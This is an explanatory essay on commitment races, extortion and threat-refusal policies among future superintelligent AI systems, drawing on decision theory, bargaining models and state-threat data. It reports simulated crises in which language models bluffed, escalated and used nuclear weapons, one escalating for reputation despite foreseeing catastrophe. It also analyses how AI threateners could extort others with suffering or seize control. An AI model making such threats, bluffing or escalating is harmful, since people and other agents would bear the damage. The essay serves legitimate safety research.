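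Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents that deserve to be called rational, and would not count Yudkowsky's agent as a consequentialist in his narrow sense. He is concerned about the AI systems that people will actually build. Under the standard theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best of whatever its opponent has done, and developers might build a system that follows one of these theories. A system might also pick up this way of thinking while it is still immature, and commit itself before it has learned a better one.

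Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and is not sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one simple game, where two people split $10 and the fair share is plainly $5, but Dai does not know how to turn that reasoning into a general theory of choice. Dai suggests that even very capable agents might simply try to win the race as cleverly as they could, or might mix racing with trading.

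The two also disagree about how worrying this is. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to handle such threats better than humans do. An agent that understands commitment races has a strong reason to stop being an easy target, and an AI system may have picked up defenses against exploitation during its development, as humans did. Dai replies that AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them might be no better at resisting threats than humans, who give in quite often. Dai also thinks exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, while a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and hand over control.

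Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when both sides can recognize a fair split. When they disagree about what is fair, as with the 100 star systems, an agent that punishes unfair demands may be punishing a rival that is also punishing what it considers unfair demands. DiGiovanni adds that a policy of resisting unfair demands changes an opponent's behavior only if the opponent lets its own demand depend on that policy. An opponent that refuses to do so for fear of being exploited is reasoning much as the resisting agent does.

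### Two claims to 51%

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) The post deals mainly with agents that are too far apart to communicate and can influence each other only by simulating what the other would do. According to the post, such agents are under no real time pressure. An agent has to settle on its commitment before it reads the other side's and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for anyone else to simulate, but neither deadline forces a superintelligence to rush.

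The post also proposes commitments that do little damage if they clash. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each chooses its claim without looking at the other's. If both claim 49%, there is no conflict. If both claim 51%, each has bound itself to destroy anything the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%.

Each starts with 50% and loses one point because of the 49% limit. Each is now two points short of its 51% claim, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, leaving both with 48%. Now that they are three points short, the penalty rises again, and their shares fall to 47.5%, then 47.25%, and so on. The shares approach 47%, the solution to *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*). The incompatible claims therefore destroy 6% of the pie, whereas a war might have destroyed all of it.

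The additional penalty discourages greed. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope that its rival had claimed only 30%. If the rival had instead claimed 51%, the agent would be cut back to 49%, which is as much as it could have had anyway. With the penalty, and with both sides applying the same rule, the agent would end up with 28% and its rival with 9%.

However, the losses rise steeply as the claims grow. If both sides claim *d* percent under this rule, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent.

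| Both sides claim | Each side keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The scheme therefore depends on each side guessing the other's claims quite closely. According to the post, superintelligent agents would probably manage this, because each would understand the other's biases as well as its own. The scheme also requires both sides to choose proportionate penalties, and an agent fails this requirement if it has already committed to causing vast suffering when anyone refuses its demand.

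Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. The argument had assumed that nobody would gain by becoming a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that makes one demand and cannot bargain, because everyone else would already have committed to refusing. But a careful agent might make an exception and give in to a rock that had issued its ultimatum without foreseeing the exception. This would avoid a destructive fight, and it seems not to encourage new ultimatums, since the exception excludes anyone who was counting on it. If many agents reason this way, though, issuing an ultimatum without thinking too hard becomes a winning strategy, and the race to commit first may return.

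A commenter on the post argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If schemers often disguised themselves as innocent rocks, everyone would learn to distrust rocks, and the disguise would stop working. The author came to think this might explain how races could end fairly better than the original explanation did, but was less certain that they would end fairly. The author still defends the narrower claim that graduated penalties can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

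### Keeping the demands and softening the conflict

More recently, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have also looked for ways to make incompatible demands less destructive without requiring agents to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. A insists on a 50% share, while B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement called renegotiation, both keep these demands but agree to a fallback. If the demands clash and both have accepted the fallback, each will try to take over without using any doomsday device. They may still fight, but the fight would do less damage.

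Either side might refuse this change for fear that a rival with less to lose from a breakdown would demand more. An aligned AI could promise not to raise its demand if its rival takes part. To make the promise believable, it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than proving what its code does now. The two sides might also insist on different improvements and so recreate the original problem.

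DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents would overcome these obstacles and neither side would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. For a target that cares about suffering, this outcome could be far better than an executed threat. But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, can verify how each would have responded to other commitments, and do not expect a rival who rejects the arrangement to punish those who accept it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need the first assumption.

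A crude early commitment could still rule out such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that its researchers have begun testing whether current models will make this kind of commitment.

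## How often would a threat that works have to be carried out?

Agents that bind themselves to incompatible demands may have to carry out their threats. Skeptics expect threats to be carried out rarely, because a threatener has no reason to cause the harm once the target has given in.

### The argument under full information

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game between a victim, who can resist or comply, and a threatener, who can accept the result or punish. Ellsberg pointed out that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off.

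Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, and the threatener would lose 5 by carrying it out. Both sides know this. Unless the threatener has bound itself to act, it will back down if the target refuses, because doing so saves it 5. The target expects this, so it refuses. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows that a threatener that has not bound itself cannot extract any money, at least with a threat it can carry out only once.

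If the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat and the target knows it, the target gives up 30 to avoid losing 100. If the target would lose 130 by giving in, it would refuse even a binding threat. The threatener would lose 5 by making such a threat, so it makes no threat. The threatened harm doesn't happen in any of these cases.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that each side knows the other's values and commitments. Clifton attributes threats being carried out to miscoordination or information problems, and full information rules out both. In practice, a threatener that doesn't know how much the target would sacrifice may ask for too much. A target that doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself may refuse, hoping the threat is a bluff, as some did in the earlier example of a threatener with many targets.

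The argument also assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that the threatener cares only about the present dispute. But a fault might trigger an automatic punishment even though the target has complied. And a threatener that expects to make more threats may want to show future targets that it punishes refusal.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something valuable that it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational. The first two methods can also make harm more likely when a threat fails, because they make it harder for the threatener to back down.

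The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied Cold War strategy, distinguished between deterrent threats, which aim to stop a rival from acting, and "compellent" threats, which demand that it change something. Sechser (2011) reports Schelling's view in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that compellent threats are harder to believe, because the side making the demand has the "last clear chance" to avoid a fight. Extortion usually has the same problem, so the threatener needs some way to make its threat believable.

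### How much should a threatener ask for?

A simple model can illustrate, but only illustrate, how often threats fail when the threatener is unsure about the target. The threatener demands a concession *d* and binds itself to cause harm if the target refuses. Causing the harm would leave the threatener worse off by *c*. The target values avoiding the harm at *v*, measured in the same units as the concession, but the threatener knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

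The target gives in if *v* is at least *d*, which has probability 1 − *d*. The threatener therefore gets *d* with probability 1 − *d* and loses *c* with probability *d*, for an average gain of *d*(1 − *d*) − *cd*. This is largest when *d* = (1 − *c*)/2. The target refuses with probability *d*, so (1 − *c*)/2 is also the share of threats that end in harm.

| Cost of carrying out the threat (*c*) | Share of threats that end in harm | Threatener's average gain per threat |
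|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.0025 |

A threat can benefit the threatener on average even if it fails half the time. A threatener that doesn't know how much its target would concede is like a shop that doesn't know what each customer would pay. A low price would sell to nearly everyone, but a higher price can earn more even though some customers refuse it. Those customers lose little, but when the target of a threat refuses, the threatener carries out the harm.

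A threatener that would lose almost nothing by carrying out its threat has little reason to keep its demand low. Such threats are both the most profitable and the most likely to end in harm.

Threatening something worse doesn't necessarily make refusal rarer either. If the harm were twice as bad, so that *v* ranged from 0 to 2, a threatener with no costs would double its demand and half of the targets would still refuse. Refusal does become rarer when the target doesn't own enough to meet the larger demand. If *v* ranged from 0 to 10 but the target had only 1 to give, the threatener would demand 1 and be refused 10% of the time. A threat of astronomical suffering against a target with limited resources might therefore rarely be refused, if the target cared enough about the suffering.

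The threatener can also learn more about the target. If it learns that *v* is between 0.5 and 1, it will demand 0.5, and the target will always give in, even if the threatener would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Demanding 0.6 would bring in only 0.48 on average, because one target in five would refuse. In this model, the threatener only needs to know *v* to within a factor of two to avoid refusals. If it knew only that *v* was between 0.25 and 1, it would still demand 0.5, and a third of targets would refuse.

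Superintelligent threateners might predict their targets well enough to choose demands that the targets will accept, even without formal disclosure. This is probably the best reason to expect them to cause less harm than human threateners.

However, some targets may refuse every demand, perhaps because they have a policy against giving in to threats. Suppose that 5% do so and the threatener can't tell which. These targets would refuse even a lower demand, so at least 5% of its threats will end in harm. If *v* is between 0.5 and 1 for the other targets, a demand of 0.5 would still gain the threatener 0.475 on average if it lost nothing by punishing refusals. A threatener that doesn't care about suffering has little reason to give up that gain to avoid a 5% chance of causing harm.

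The exact percentages depend on the assumption that every value of *v* in the range is equally likely. The model also leaves out haggling and retaliation, and assumes that the target believes the threat.

### Reputation and many targets

A threatener that deals with many targets has to consider how punishing one will affect the other targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on a website about s-risks, says that carrying out a threat shows ruthlessness and makes later threats more credible, while backing down makes them less credible. But the page adds that making threats at all shows that an agent is willing to be very uncooperative. Others may cooperate less in return, and the threatener may lose the chance to trade with its target.

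In the model above, with *v* between 0 and 1, these effects change the cost of carrying out a threat. If the direct cost is 0.1 but the reputation gained is worth 0.3 in future concessions, the net cost is −0.2, so the best demand is 0.6 and 60% of targets refuse. If punishing a target instead lost the threatener 0.5 in trade, on top of the direct cost, the total cost would be 0.6 and only 20% would refuse.

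A reputation for ruthlessness is most useful when others cannot see what an agent has committed to. If AI systems could inspect one another's code, a threatener could show its commitment directly and would have less need to punish one target as a warning to others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also notes that where inspection is impossible, a threatener might carry out part of a threat to prove that it means the rest. Some of the harm would then occur even if the target later gave in.

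Violence can also occur without any concern for reputation. Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, studied a criminal gang that has to invest in advance in its ability to retaliate, while its potential victims don't know how much it has invested. They looked for equilibria in which people rely only on threats they would want to carry out when the time came. The only equilibrium has no extortion when there are few potential victims, but when the number is large, every equilibrium includes extortion and expected losses from violence.

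Peaceful extortion would be unstable here because if every victim always paid, the gang could still collect while saving the money it would have invested in the ability to hurt them. But if the victims expected this, they would have no reason to pay. So some doubt about the gang's strength has to remain, and some victims will refuse a gang that turns out to be able to hurt them.

*Extortion* (1998), a second paper by Konrad and Skaperdas, again found that gangs can destroy property in equilibrium. Gangs that look ahead often waste fewer resources than shortsighted ones, but not always. If this carries over to AI systems, looking ahead would often make a superintelligent extortionist less destructive, but not harmless.

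Their result about the number of victims could support either side of the debate. If two or three superintelligences divided the reachable universe, each would have only a few potential targets, which might make it unprofitable to invest in extortion. But a system that already had vast computing power for other purposes might need little extra investment. If the targets could verify what it had built, the uncertainty that leads to violence in the gang model would disappear.

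### What happens when states make threats

Threats between states provide some evidence about how often real threats fail. Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as giving up territory, and threatened military force if it did not. He left out threats made during wars and demands to accept something the threatener had already seized.

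The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, while other threats succeeded one time in eight. This fits the idea that targets often refuse because they doubt the threatener's resolve.

In the other 59% of cases, the threat was not always carried out. Some targets partly complied, and some threateners were bluffing or lost interest. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove it out by force. Iran rejected American demands to release the embassy hostages in 1979 and freed them in 1981, but by then the threat of force had faded. Sechser's dataset records whether the threatener used force and whether more than about a hundred people died on the target's side, but the article does not report what share of all threats were carried out.

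Sechser also found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 18% of their threats against states without them, compared with 46% for other pairings. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining that covers more than 200 threats, explains that using such weapons for coercion would harm the threatener too much for the threat to be credible unless its survival were at stake. Sechser's own explanation is that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful threatener, because their reputations are at greater risk.

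Nuclear threats have often failed, but since 1945 no state has used a nuclear weapon to punish a refused demand. This is encouraging only if a superintelligence would risk comparable losses by carrying out a threat. A government that used nuclear weapons would risk retaliation and condemnation, but an AI system indifferent to suffering might lose only some computing power.

States also choose when to make threats, which makes it hard to apply their success rates elsewhere. A government may not make a threat it expects to be refused, and its target may give in early if it expects a demand it can't resist. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that when states can choose whether to enter a crisis, those that do tend to be evenly matched, so nobody can predict the result. They found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time. If AI systems could predict each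 other better than governments can, fewer of their disputes would be uncertain enough to lead to an open threat.

### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have also placed AI systems in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

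The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of cases and held firm or escalated in the rest. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up, so many of its threats were probably bluffs. Payne did not report how many threats the models carried out after an opponent refused to comply. The models' actions roughly matched their announced intentions 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini, but these figures cover all announcements, not just threats.

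The games also included accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one and telling only that model. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident had made one of GPT-5.2's choices more extreme. Those two wars show how error can lead to harm that nobody chose, but the researcher set the accident rate, so the results don't indicate how often real systems would fail.

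Concern for reputation also contributed to escalation. In one game against a copy of itself, Claude recognized that escalating further risked catastrophe but did so sharply anyway, reasoning that backing down would teach rivals everywhere that pressure works.

The design encouraged this kind of behavior. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and several scenarios described backing down as disastrous. Some gave the entire prize to whoever was ahead at a deadline. The models could not inspect each other or sign binding agreements, two tools that might let superintelligences avoid a fight. The sample was also small. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* points out that all the simulations were in English and investigates whether cultural associations in other languages could make models more restrained.

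Earlier simulations produced similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five language models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated during it. But in another set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a capable model will not necessarily escalate in a crisis.

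The same model can also behave very differently when its circumstances change. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. An AI system that seldom carried out threats when it had time to wait might carry them out much more often when it was about to lose.

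## Would a policy of refusing threats deter them?

A threatener that expects its target to refuse usually has no reason to make the threat. Skeptics therefore argue that capable AI systems could protect themselves from extortion with a refusal policy, a standing rule, known to others in advance, that they will reject threats.

Suppose a threatener gains *G* if its threat succeeds and loses *C* if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the threat is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If the target never gives in, the threat is worth −*C*, and the threatener does better by leaving the target alone. The argument applies to extortion because an extortionist, by definition, has no reason to cause the harm except to make the target give in.

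The philosopher Derek Parfit explored a policy of ignoring threats in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The victim can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since the bomber would then gain nothing by making them. But one day the bomber forgets the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bomber carries out his threat, killing them both.

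Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore the threat in his story. The story contains the two main difficulties with refusal policies. Someone may make a threat despite the policy, and the target then has to decide whether sticking to the policy is worth a disaster.

### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) defends a theory of rational choice under which the target should often refuse even then. In one example, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victims perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

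Under causal decision theory, the most popular decision theory among philosophers, an agent compares the effects of each act. Once the program is running, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The blackmailer runs the program because she can foresee this.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she will have predicted that too and will never have run the program. Refusing therefore looks better, even to an agent holding the blackmail letter. Supporters call the wider family of such theories logical decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory in a leading philosophy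 journal.

This doesn't require the agent to believe that it can change the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent to a calculator working out 6288 + 1048. It would be odd to imagine a working calculator giving a different answer while the sum stayed the same. They think it is equally odd for an agent to imagine making a different choice while an accurate prediction of that choice stayed the same.

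The blackmailer doesn't have to be perfect. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. An agent following the theory would then refuse even though it knew that she had made a mistake and that the information was about to come out. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

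If giving in means a loss of *K* and the threatened harm a loss of *H*, a policy of refusing is better only when the chance of being threatened anyway is below *K*/*H*. For a harm a million times as bad as the concession, that chance would have to be less than one in a million. Logical decision theory therefore doesn't support refusing every threat. A threat of astronomical suffering might be among the hardest to refuse, because the harm is so large compared with almost any concession. However, an agent that gave in might face many further demands, which would increase *K* and strengthen the case for refusing.

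### Is it rational to refuse?

Many philosophers find the advice to refuse threats hard to accept. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once and will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz calls it "insane" not to pay. Someone who refuses blackmail would probably not have been blackmailed, but this person already has been, and no choice they make now can change that.

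MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The left box is free, and the right one costs $100. Long ago, a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she did expect this, and you can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn to death, because agents who take the left box almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

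Supporters of the theory reply that an agent should be judged by how well it does across all the situations it might face. By that measure, taking the left box does well because it saves $100 nearly every time. Schwarz answers that this measure is in dispute. Among agents who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better overall only because they receive fewer letters, and they might not receive fewer, since that depends on who else is around.

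MacAskill also objects that someone can predict an agent without running anything like its decision procedure. For example, a predictor might know only whether a person is English or Scottish, and that the two groups tend to choose differently. MacAskill argues that an agent following functional decision theory would most naturally treat this link as a statistical correlation and ignore it. By the same reasoning, if a threatener chose targets by a crude rule such as "systems from this developer usually give in," a target following the theory might give in.

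Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer that ours would show without one. The two calculators are doing the same sum if the sign means "positive" in that country and different sums if it means "negative," and examining the inside of the machines wouldn't tell us which it means.

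Deterrence doesn't depend on settling this debate, though. An agent that follows causal decision theory can see in advance that being known to refuse threats is useful, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse. Schwarz points out that an agent doesn't need a new theory either if it is so proud or vengeful that it would rather take the blackmailer down than submit.

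AI systems might not acquire such a disposition. DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure that would select for logical decision theory, and cites Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, one common kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that look best when the agent treats the other side's prediction as fixed. In the blackmail case, that means paying. A system trained this way could still bind itself to refuse, but it would have to think of doing so before the threat arrived.

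### Giving in just rarely enough

Refusing outright is a harsh response to a demand that is only slightly unfair, especially if the other side thinks the demand is fair. Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), proposed accepting some unfair deals, but only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it.

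In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent insists on defecting in a single round while the other cooperates throughout, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. The second agent would score 9 instead of 8 by accepting, but then every agent that could read its code would make the same demand.

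Suppose instead that the other agent honestly believes a split of 13 to 11 in its own favor is fair. Yudkowsky suggests settling on something like 11 for the other agent and 10 for oneself. Both score more than 8, but the other agent gains nothing from its view of fairness, because it would have scored 12 by agreeing to an equal split.

A later version of the rule uses chance instead of a reduced deal. If someone splitting $10 offers you $4 and keeps $6, you accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the proposer makes slightly less than $5 on average. If the offer is only $1, you accept with a probability slightly below five ninths. You still accept most unfair offers, but proposers make less from them than from an even split. Yudkowsky's view that sensible agents would not race to commit is based on this rule.

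Supporters apply the same rule to threats, as in this version of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, they crash and each loses 100. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would gain 2 on average, and the target of the threat regards this as the fair payoff.

A bully now commits to going straight. If the target swerves 97% of the time, the bully gets an average of 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03, or 1.85, which is less than the 2 it would get from the coin toss. The target loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if it never swerved. A very small chance of refusal is enough to deter the bully because the crash is so bad for it.

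The result is less reassuring if the bully loses less in a crash. If it lost only 1, a target that swerved 97% of the time would leave it with an average of 4.82, making bullying very worthwhile. To bring that average below 2, the target would have to swerve less than half the time. The table shows results for other crash losses. Its last column covers pure extortion, where the threatener has nothing to offer and its fair payoff is zero.

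| Cost of a crash to the bully | Refusals needed if the fair payoff is 2 | Refusals needed if the fair payoff is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | just over 3 in 105 (3%) | just over 5 in 105 (5%) |
| 10 | just over 20% | just over 33% |
| 1 | just over 50% | just over 83% |
| 0 | just over 60% | 100% |

If a threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out a threat, the target must therefore refuse almost every time to deter it. An AI system that is indifferent to suffering may lose almost nothing by causing it. If the threatener has also irrevocably committed itself, it will carry out the threat every time the target refuses.

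The rule can still work well, because the refusals happen only if somebody makes the threat. Suppose 1,000 agents could extort a target, and each would gain 5 if it succeeded and lose 1 by carrying out a refused threat. The target refuses slightly more than five times in six, so making a threat loses on average. Suppose 990 of the agents check this policy and leave the target alone, while the other 10 threaten it anyway. About 8 of those 10 will carry out their threats. A target that always gave in would lose far more of its resources, since all 1,000 agents would have a reason to threaten it, but none of those threats would end in harm. Refusal therefore protects the target from being robbed but leads to some executed threats, and their number depends on how many threateners ignore the policy.

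### Threateners that do not look

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. As noted earlier, DiGiovanni objects that a threatener may refuse to adjust to this policy, just as the agent using it refuses to adjust to the threatener.

A threatener that commits to a threat without checking whether its target would refuse cares only about how targets behave on average. In the example where it loses 1 when a target refuses and gains 5 when one gives in, it profits if more than one target in six gives in. If it lost 100 from each refusal, more than 95% would have to give in. When the threatener loses little from a refusal, a single agent can't do much to protect itself by refusing, because the threatener is responding to all the other targets and would stop only if refusal were very common.

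This could still favor the skeptic. Kokotajlo argues that an agent has a strong incentive to bully only if it expects to meet pushovers. If most agents have some defense against exploitation, bullying wastes resources and starts fights. So a threatener that ignores individual policies could still learn that threats in general aren't worth making, provided it forms accurate beliefs before committing itself.

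The policy would also succeed if nearly every agent adopted it independently, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. For that to happen, agents under pressure to commit before they communicate would have to reason so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining the others'. Two systems might both accept logical decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or start from different beliefs. There is also no single best way to bargain that every intelligent system would discover, because the best way depends on whom an agent expects to meet. A system that has dealt mostly with stubborn agents may learn a different approach from one that has dealt mostly with flexible ones.

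Soto points out that both sides can use the same strategy. A target can reject unfair demands so that the threatener's best response is to be fair. But the threatener can also punish the target according to how far the target's idea of fairness is from its own, so that the target's best response is to adopt the threatener's idea. Each side is trying to change the other's behavior, and it isn't obvious which should give way.

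Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents won't compete to make each other adapt. If an opponent tried this in the $10 game and offered him only $1, he would refuse, and the opponent would lose $9. Soto answers that the refuser would also lose $1. Losing $1 hardly matters, but a target threatened with astronomical suffering could lose far more than the threatener. Yudkowsky also acknowledges a structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have without deriving them from first principles.

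Targets may tend to win. For example, many of them could agree to refuse threats and to punish anyone who extorted one of them. But threateners could also coordinate, and neither side of the debate has worked out which advantage is larger.

### Disagreements about what is fair

The softer rule needs a fair payoff to compare each demand with. In the Chicken example, tossing a coin seems fair because the two drivers are in the same position. Most disputes are less symmetrical. An agent's preferences also have no natural unit, so multiplying all of its payoffs by ten would not change its behavior but would change what counts as an equal split. In his 2013 proposal, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asks how an agent should use it. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes his proposal, gives each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel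 exploited, and these sets can differ between players.

The softer rule can lead to fights even when both sides are honest and neither wants to exploit the other. In the earlier dispute over 100 star systems, A thinks it should get 67, while B thinks A's fair share is 50. If A commits to demanding 67 and B follows the softer rule, B accepts just under 75% of the time. The rest of the time, they fight and neither gets anything.

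In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a gentler arrangement in which each agent would get what the *other* considers its fair share. A would get 50 star systems, B would get 33, and the remaining 17 would go unused. Nobody would fight, and neither agent could gain by exaggerating its own claim, since its views affect only what the other receives.

However, that also means an agent can cut the other's share without losing anything itself, and could threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version discourages such threats by making both sides lose something with each step away from fairness. The renegotiation proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues relies on a related idea. DiGiovanni explains that an agent can safely agree to a less destructive fallback if the fallback is no better for the other side than getting everything it demanded.

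Two sides can disagree about what is fair even in apparent extortion, because the threatener may sincerely believe that the target owes it the concession. Suppose A thinks it has a right to a galaxy because it got there first, and B thinks galaxies should be shared equally. B will see A's demand for the galaxy as extortion, while A will see it as recovering its property. If both have a policy of refusing demands they consider unfair, each will refuse the other's.

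### Telling threats from other things

An agent that refused everything that sounded like a threat would soon be in trouble. If a bank says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage, that is a warning, because repossessing the house would recover some of the bank's money. Parfit's test for a threat is whether carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off too. Supporters of refusal policies accept a similar test and would comply with a warning.

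The test gives awkward results when the speaker has a reputation to protect. A bank might lose money on one repossession but go ahead anyway so that its other borrowers keep paying. A government might likewise spend more on jailing a thief than the thief stole. Both actions are costly in the single case but worthwhile overall, so a refuser would be unwise to expect refusal to stop them.

Among AI systems, whether refusal deters threats may depend on facts that are very hard to check. Suppose A says it will build an enormous workforce of digital minds whose design involves suffering, unless B pays for a painless design. If A wants the workforce and the painful design is cheaper, A is offering B a trade, which B may be glad to accept. If A chose the painful design to get money from B, A is extorting B, and paying would encourage more extortion. To tell the difference, B would need to know what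 A would have built if B had not existed.

A could also alter its own preferences so that it enjoyed punishing anyone who refused it. Carrying out the threat would then be in A's interest, so the threat would count as a warning under Parfit's test. Supporters of refusal answer that B should still treat it as a threat if A changed its preferences to influence B. But B would then have to know A's history as well as its present goals.

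The softer rule also depends on how much A would lose by carrying out a threat, which B may not know. Supporters advise an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright, or to give in only as often as it knows to be safe. This protects the agent's resources, but uncertainty then leads to more refusals and so potentially to more executed threats.

The earlier problem of the "rock with an ultimatum" also applies here. As Dai points out, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, so a threatener has a reason to resemble a boulder. It might erase its memory of why it made a demand, or send a simple machine that delivers an ultimatum and can't negotiate. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to offer refunds.

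The natural reply is that a refuser should look for whoever benefits. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the program that publishes the information is mindless, but a person wrote it and collects the money, so the refuser should treat the program as part of that person's threat.

This works when the target can trace the machine to its maker, but it helps less if the target can't, or if the maker no longer exists. MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mechanism. A long series of cases could lead from a simple physical process to an agent that fully understands what it is doing, with only a tiny change at each step. A target whose policy treats the two ends differently must draw a line somewhere, and a clever threatener could try to stay just on the side where the target gives in. If the target instead refuses anything that might have a threatener behind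 it, it will sometimes suffer harm that it could have avoided without encouraging threats.

### Unexploited but still harmed

Kokotajlo has suggested designing an AI system to check each action it considers and rule out any that amounts to giving in to exploitation. An opponent could look for cases the check misses, but Kokotajlo thinks this would be a serious problem mainly if the opponent were far more intelligent than the system or could simulate it in detail. Even then, the system could treat any deal that was surprisingly good for the opponent as suspicious.

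DiGiovanni objected that the constraint protects the system only if potential exploiters respond to it. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation differs from harm. An exploiter benefits from what it does, so an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them. But it can still suffer terribly if others have already committed themselves to hurting anyone who refuses. An agent that cares only about results should therefore adopt the constraint only if it expects to meet few such opponents.

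The two largely agree that refusing to reward such opponents may be the right policy and still lead to the harm the target most wanted to prevent.

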